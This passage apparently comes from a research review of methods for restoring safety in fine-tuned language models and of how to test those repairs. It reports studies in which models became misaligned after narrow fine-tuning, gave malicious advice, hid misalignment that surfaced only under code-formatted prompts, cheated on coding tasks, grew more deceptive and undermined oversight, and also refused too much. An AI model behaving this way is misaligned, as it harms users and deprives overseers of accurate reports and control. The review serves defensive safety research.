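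What a model learned earlier also affects how it generalises from alignment examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing their spec, a written description of how they should behave, before the usual alignment fine-tuning. Two models given identical alignment fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents had discussed. The same replayed safety examples might therefore protect one model more broadly than another.

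Both projects studied alignment training, not replay during someone else's fine-tuning. Their results suggest what kind of examples to replay, but not how many a firm would need or whether the benefit would last when the firm trains on its own data. Bakman and colleagues' general safety data consisted of questions with safe answers, and answers that also explain their reasons might work better against context confusion. Testing this directly would be fairly cheap, since the models are small and the datasets are public.

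## Restoring safety after it has been lost

A short repair stage with very little data is enough to make a chat model refuse harmful requests again after fine-tuning has led it to answer them. It is less clear whether the model also regains its judgement about when to refuse, or the rest of its good behaviour.

### One refusal, ten updates

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired damaged chat models by training each one on a single example, a request for help bypassing security checks followed by a two-sentence refusal. They trained for ten epochs, which here means ten updates.

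To find the example, they collected 256 harmful requests and had Llama-2-7B-Chat refuse each one. They then searched for the example that brought a damaged model's answers to harmful requests closest to the original model's, while keeping its answers on the new task close to the fine-tuned model's. The repair trained each model on the supplied refusal with the ordinary next-token loss, so it was a form of proxy replay for every model except Llama 2.

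The table shows the percentage of 330 harmful requests that each model answered. The last column gives the score on the new task before and after the repair.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 100 harmful examples | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 | – |
| Mistral 7B, 100 harmful examples | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 100 harmful examples | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 | – |
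| Llama 3.1 8B, dialogue summaries | 1.5 | 30.9 | 0.0 | 71.3 / 71.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics and 100 harmful examples | 1.5 | 93.6 | 0.0 | 84.7 / 84.7 |
| Mistral 7B, school mathematics and 100 harmful examples | 23.6 | 97.0 | 17.3 | 51.2 / 51.1 |

The repair took a minute or two of GPU time and worked about as well after training on 1,000 harmful examples as after 100. Zhang and colleagues used ten examples to repair GPT-4.1 because they could train it only through OpenAI's service, which requires at least ten.

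All the repaired models in the table answered fewer harmful requests than the originals did, so the training did more than restore their old behaviour. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's prevention experiments, supplied refusals had the same effect but also caused a lot of over-refusal.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that repair is also quick after harmless fine-tuning. Training all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 ordinary instructions raised its harmful-compliance rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. Ten safety examples were enough to lower the rate to 0% in models damaged this way, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000 instructions.

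### Why one example can be enough

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that refusals change a model in only a few directions. They applied singular value decomposition to the gradient of the loss on one refusal. The k directions with the largest singular values σ account for this share of the gradient's squared length:

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

In Llama 3.1, 20 directions out of thousands accounted for 92%, and in the other three open models 20 directions accounted for 86% to 95%. The gradient from the chosen example also overlapped strongly with the average gradient from all 256 refusals, at 0.85 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a second refusal would mostly change the weights in the same way as the first. Changing the weights along just the top 20 directions was enough to restore the models' refusals.

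Some of this concentration is inevitable, because the gradient from one text can't have more directions than the text has tokens. The choice of refusal also matters. After Zhang and colleagues repaired Llama 2 with a refusal about malware, it still answered 16.4% of the harmful requests. The rate was 15.2% with a refusal to give personal financial advice, and between 0% and 0.3% with general refusals. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) also cites work that could not cleanly separate changes to safety from changes to capability, and therefore disputes this account.

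Zhang and colleagues also prove that if the loss curves sharply in only about r directions, the number of updates needed to learn the refusal grows in proportion to r and doesn't depend on the number of weights. In their tests, Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all converged within ten epochs. But the proof concerns the loss on the safety example, so it doesn't show whether a model learns when to refuse.

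Adding more safety examples hardly reduced harmful compliance, but it noticeably lowered task scores. We would expect this if every refusal pushes the weights in the same direction, because the first example would supply most of the correction and more examples would push the model further than safety requires. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but a related experiment in their appendix supports it. They multiplied the correction from one refusal by a factor α. The correction was too weak when α was below 0.8 and worked when α was between about 1.0 and 1.2. Above 1.2, task performance fell rapidly because the model began refusing harmless requests.

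### Whether the model can still tell requests apart

That appendix experiment is the only place where Zhang and colleagues discuss over-refusal. They didn't use XSTest or a similar benchmark, and their three new tasks (database queries, dialogue summaries and school mathematics) look nothing like harmful requests. Llama 2's score on MT-bench, a test of open conversation, was unchanged after the repair. That is some evidence against broad over-refusal, but MT-bench isn't designed to measure it.

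The one-example repair reduced task accuracy much more in a later study, *HyperSafe*. Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) applied the repair to Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B models that they had fine-tuned on 12 harmless datasets. On the same benchmark of harmful requests, average compliance fell from 22.2% to 2.3% for Llama and from 30.8% to 6.6% for Qwen. But average task accuracy also fell, from 69.3% to 54.0% for Llama and from 73.0% to 66.6% for Qwen.

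Five of the 12 datasets account for nearly all of Llama's loss. Accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, fell from 86.6% to 18.8%, and scores on the general-instruction dataset OpenHermes fell from 54.9% to 16.4%. Scores on yes-or-no questions and news classification barely changed. Refusals or wrongly formatted answers could explain the drop on general instructions, but Aliev and colleagues don't describe the wrong answers. Although the two studies used different versions of Llama and Qwen and different fine-tuning methods, a firm shouldn't assume that a one-example repair will preserve performance on its own task.

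A model can refuse more requests without getting better at telling unsafe ones from harmless ones. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) removed layers from language models to make them smaller, then retrained them to restore their skills. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe requests but also 51% of harmless ones. Retraining on a mixture that included safety data reproduced this behaviour. Without the safety data, the retrained model refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones.

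Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a rough measure of how well each model tells the requests apart:

97 − 51 = 46

50 − 6 = 44.

By this measure, the two models distinguish the requests almost equally well and differ mainly in how readily they refuse. Reporting only the refusal rate on unsafe requests would make the first model look almost twice as good.

Guo and colleagues found some evidence that a damaged model still recognises harmful requests. Without retraining the damaged models, they made them begin every answer with an apology such as "I'm sorry". Harmful compliance fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another that had received much more safety training. They also found that the internal signal favouring refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal favouring compliance had become stronger. Both results suggest that the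 damage suppresses the ability to refuse rather than erasing it, and they conclude that refusal is partly a shallow mechanism near the model's output that is easy to break and restore.

The forced apology is weaker evidence than it seems, because an answer that begins "I'm sorry" is likely to continue as a refusal whatever the user asked. The experiment would need to force the same opening on harmless requests too. If the model still helped with those, that would show that it can distinguish them from harmful ones.

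### Emergent misalignment and its reversal

A model can also become unsafe in ways that have little to do with refusals. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on many unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when GPT-4o began to give malicious answers to ordinary questions after they trained it to write insecure code without warning the user. Training on bad advice can have the same effect. GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

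Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a short repair stage could reverse most of this. They took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers to 44 test prompts were misaligned, representing a single ambiguous case. They report using 120 repair examples in the text and 200 in a summary table, while 35 steps of four would make 140. Any of these totals is a small fraction of the 6,000 examples that caused the damage.

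Repeating the repair with correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, left 0.5% of answers misaligned after the same 35 steps. GPT-4o had written the correct answers in both datasets, so the repair was close to self-generated replay.

The damage may have been easy to reverse because much of it had a common source. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal states into features, and found one feature associated with toxic characters in fiction and other text. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the damaged models behave better. If one feature drives bad behaviour on many subjects, training on correct answers about any one of those subjects could help weaken it.

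The reversal was incomplete, however. On a wider set of tests, all kinds of misbehaviour decreased, but some were still above their original levels after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that correct data from another domain mainly suppresses the spread of the bad behaviour, while correct data from the same domain does more to undo the training that caused it.

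They advise developers to prioritize checking the correctness of data used near the end of training. This makes sense if a hundred or so late examples can change a model so much, since late errors might damage it as quickly as late corrections repair it. The advice doesn't mean that earlier data can safely go unchecked, and the repair experiment didn't compare the same errors at different points in a run.

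### Answer length and repeated damage

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) questioned how robust such recoveries are in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained adapters on Qwen2.5 14B with risky financial advice, then safe financial advice, then risky advice again. The data contained 6,000 pairs of answers, with one risky and one safe answer to each question. During training, they repeatedly gave the model eight harmless questions and counted the misaligned answers.

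At first, the model seemed to recover even better than GPT-4o had. Misalignment dropped within about 40 safe examples, and retraining on the risky advice did not bring it back, so the repair seemed to have made the model immune.

Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar and repeated the experiment, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again, so the apparent immunity had depended on the difference in length.

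The evidence is less clear on whether length also explains the fast recovery. Rao and colleagues write in the abstract that rapid realignment largely disappears after they control for length. But their caption for the length-matched results describes a trend of realignment soon after that control, and their discussion describes models going through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. They don't quantify how much recovery slowed. The experiment therefore shows that a repaired model can be vulnerable to the same damage again and that dataset details can hide this, but it doesn't show that repair fails once the answers have equal lengths.

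Longer answers also provide more training signal, so a repeat of the test should match the number of tokens in the loss as well as the number of examples.

Other work on repeated cycles of damage and repair is also discouraging. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately weakened the safety of chat models and then tried to restore it with several kinds of fine-tuning on safety data. The repairs only partly worked. The most effective method was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, but it also reduced general ability the most. As the cycles continued, the models lost general ability and became harder to repair, but also harder to damage. In a few cases, repairing a model that had resisted the damage made it less safe.

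These results are hard to reconcile with the near-perfect recoveries achieved with one example. The studies differ in their data, training methods and safety tests, so the disagreement has no obvious single cause.

### Bad behaviour that remains in the old context

A repaired model may also behave well on standard questions but badly on prompts that resemble the damaging data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions.

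They then asked the same questions with a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as a Python string. The questions still had nothing to do with programming, but the format resembled the insecure-code data. Misaligned answers became about ten times as common, revealing a small remaining risk that the standard test had almost completely missed. These answers still made up only 0.41% of the total, which would be about ten out of 2,400. The original GPT-4o gave none.

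For this kind of damage, mixing good conversations into the damaging data left far more hidden misalignment than a separate repair stage did. When insecure code made up 20% of the training set, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but 22.3% were misaligned with the coding prompt. This is probably because the mixture kept reinforcing the bad behaviour throughout training, so the model could learn to behave well in conversation and badly around code. Replay can protect old behaviour from side effects, but it does not replace removing bad examples from the target data.

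### Repairs that use no replay

Developers have many ways to restore safety without training on old examples. Seth and colleagues collected more than 30 methods in a software library, SafeTune, so that others can compare them on the same damaged models. The library groups them into four families:

| Family | What it does | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Edits the weights of the finished model | The damaged model and one or two reference models |
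| Hardening | Repeats the fine-tuning with a safety constraint | The original model and the fine-tuning data |
| Unlearning | Trains the finished model away from harmful content | Examples to forget and examples to keep |
| Steering | Changes the model's internal states or word choices as it answers | Directions or settings prepared in advance |

Hardening is prevention, because it replaces the run that caused the damage, and some of its methods mix in safety data. Many recovery methods begin by subtracting the weights of a reference model from those of a version with extra safety training:

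safety change = aligned weights − reference weights.

They then use this difference to correct the damaged model without further training. Such an edit takes seconds, but it relies on the same change to the weights having the same effect after fine-tuning. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the damage remains in the model and the developer must apply the correction every time the model answers.

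Aliev and colleagues' HyperSafe also leaves the damaged model unchanged. A small side network, 3% to 4% of the model's size, reads the model's internal states and scores each request from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). Requests that score above 0.5 get a refusal, and the fine-tuned model answers the others normally.

HyperSafe produces the side network from 50 ordinary prompts, using a generator trained on other fine-tuned models, as in Tang and colleagues' method. Aliev and colleagues trained the generator on 18 models, using about 7,000 harmful examples. A firm that uses HyperSafe doesn't need any safety data of its own, but only because the generator's training already included it.

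With HyperSafe, average harmful compliance fell from 19–31% to 0.1% or less on models outside the generator's training data. Average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5% for Llama and from 73.0% to 72.8% for Qwen. The losses were uneven, and Llama's accuracy on news classification fell by about 3.5 points. These results show that HyperSafe rarely blocks ordinary requests, but the tasks don't include harmless requests that sound dangerous.

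A comparison by Aliev and colleagues shows why harmful compliance is a poor measure by itself. They trained a version of the generator without the part of the loss that teaches it to let safe requests through. Harmful compliance fell slightly, from 0.1% to 0.0%, but average task accuracy on four datasets dropped from 61.6% to 48.9% because the side network blocked too many safe requests.

HyperSafe, at least in this form, also can't correct emergent misalignment, because it judges the user's request, and a misaligned model can give a dangerous answer to an innocent question.

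### What a sound test of repair must measure

Harmful compliance is still the first thing to measure, but counting refusals does not measure it reliably. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) scored 91,090 answers to harmful requests for both explicit refusal and harmful content. The two scores disagreed on about 11% of the answers, mostly because the model had answered safely without refusing in recognisable words. In the same study, undamaged Mistral 7B explicitly refused only 16% to 18% of one set of harmful requests. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' one-example study, which used a different set, only 23.6% of the model's answers counted as harmful. A repair that replaces vague but safe answers with firm refusals could therefore greatly raise the refusal rate while barely changing the rate of harmful answers.

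Over-refusal should be tested separately. SafeTune averages refusal rates over seven benchmarks but reports over-refusal separately, and Seth and colleagues warn that a higher average doesn't prove a model is safer. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) tested a repair method for reasoning models on XSTest and found no over-refusal problem, although it identified refusals by matching phrases. The results should always include the original model, because faithfully repairing a model that refused too much will also restore that fault.

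A model's honesty can change without affecting its refusals. Wang and colleagues found that a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems scored 0% on their main misalignment test but had become more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight. A test of repair should therefore include situations in which the model could gain something by misleading the user, for example by reporting that a failed task succeeded. Questions about common misconceptions, like those in the TruthfulQA benchmark, don't test for this kind of dishonesty. Dubiński and colleagues' repaired model did about as well on them as the original GPT-4o, even though it still misbehaved when given coding prompts.

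The test should also cover contexts missing from the repair data. Some should be very different from anything in the repair data, to show whether the good behaviour spreads. Others should look like the data that caused the damage, with the same format, subject or system prompt but a harmless question. Detecting rare failures requires many samples. If a model misbehaves in 0.4% of its answers, a test of 100 answers has about a two-thirds chance of containing no failures.

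Finally, a repaired model has to stay safe when it is fine-tuned again. The one-example repair is a particular concern because it trains on the same text ten times. Refusals learned this way might be as fragile as the mathematical skill of Sheikh's drilled model, and Zhang and colleagues did not fine-tune their repaired models again to check.

A durability test would fine-tune the repaired model and the original on the same new data. Let R₁ and R₂ be the repaired model's harmful-compliance rates before and after this training, and O₁ and O₂ the original's. The extra fragility is then

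(R₂ − R₁) − (O₂ − O₁).

If harmful compliance rises from 2% to 20% in the original model and from 0% to 60% in the repaired model, the repaired model's extra fragility is 42 points (60 minus 18), even though it looked safer at the start. The comparison should use several kinds of new data and measure over-refusal and honesty as well as harmful compliance. Testing a third model, damaged in the same way but repaired with a few hundred varied safety examples, would show whether the fragility comes from the damage or from the repair.
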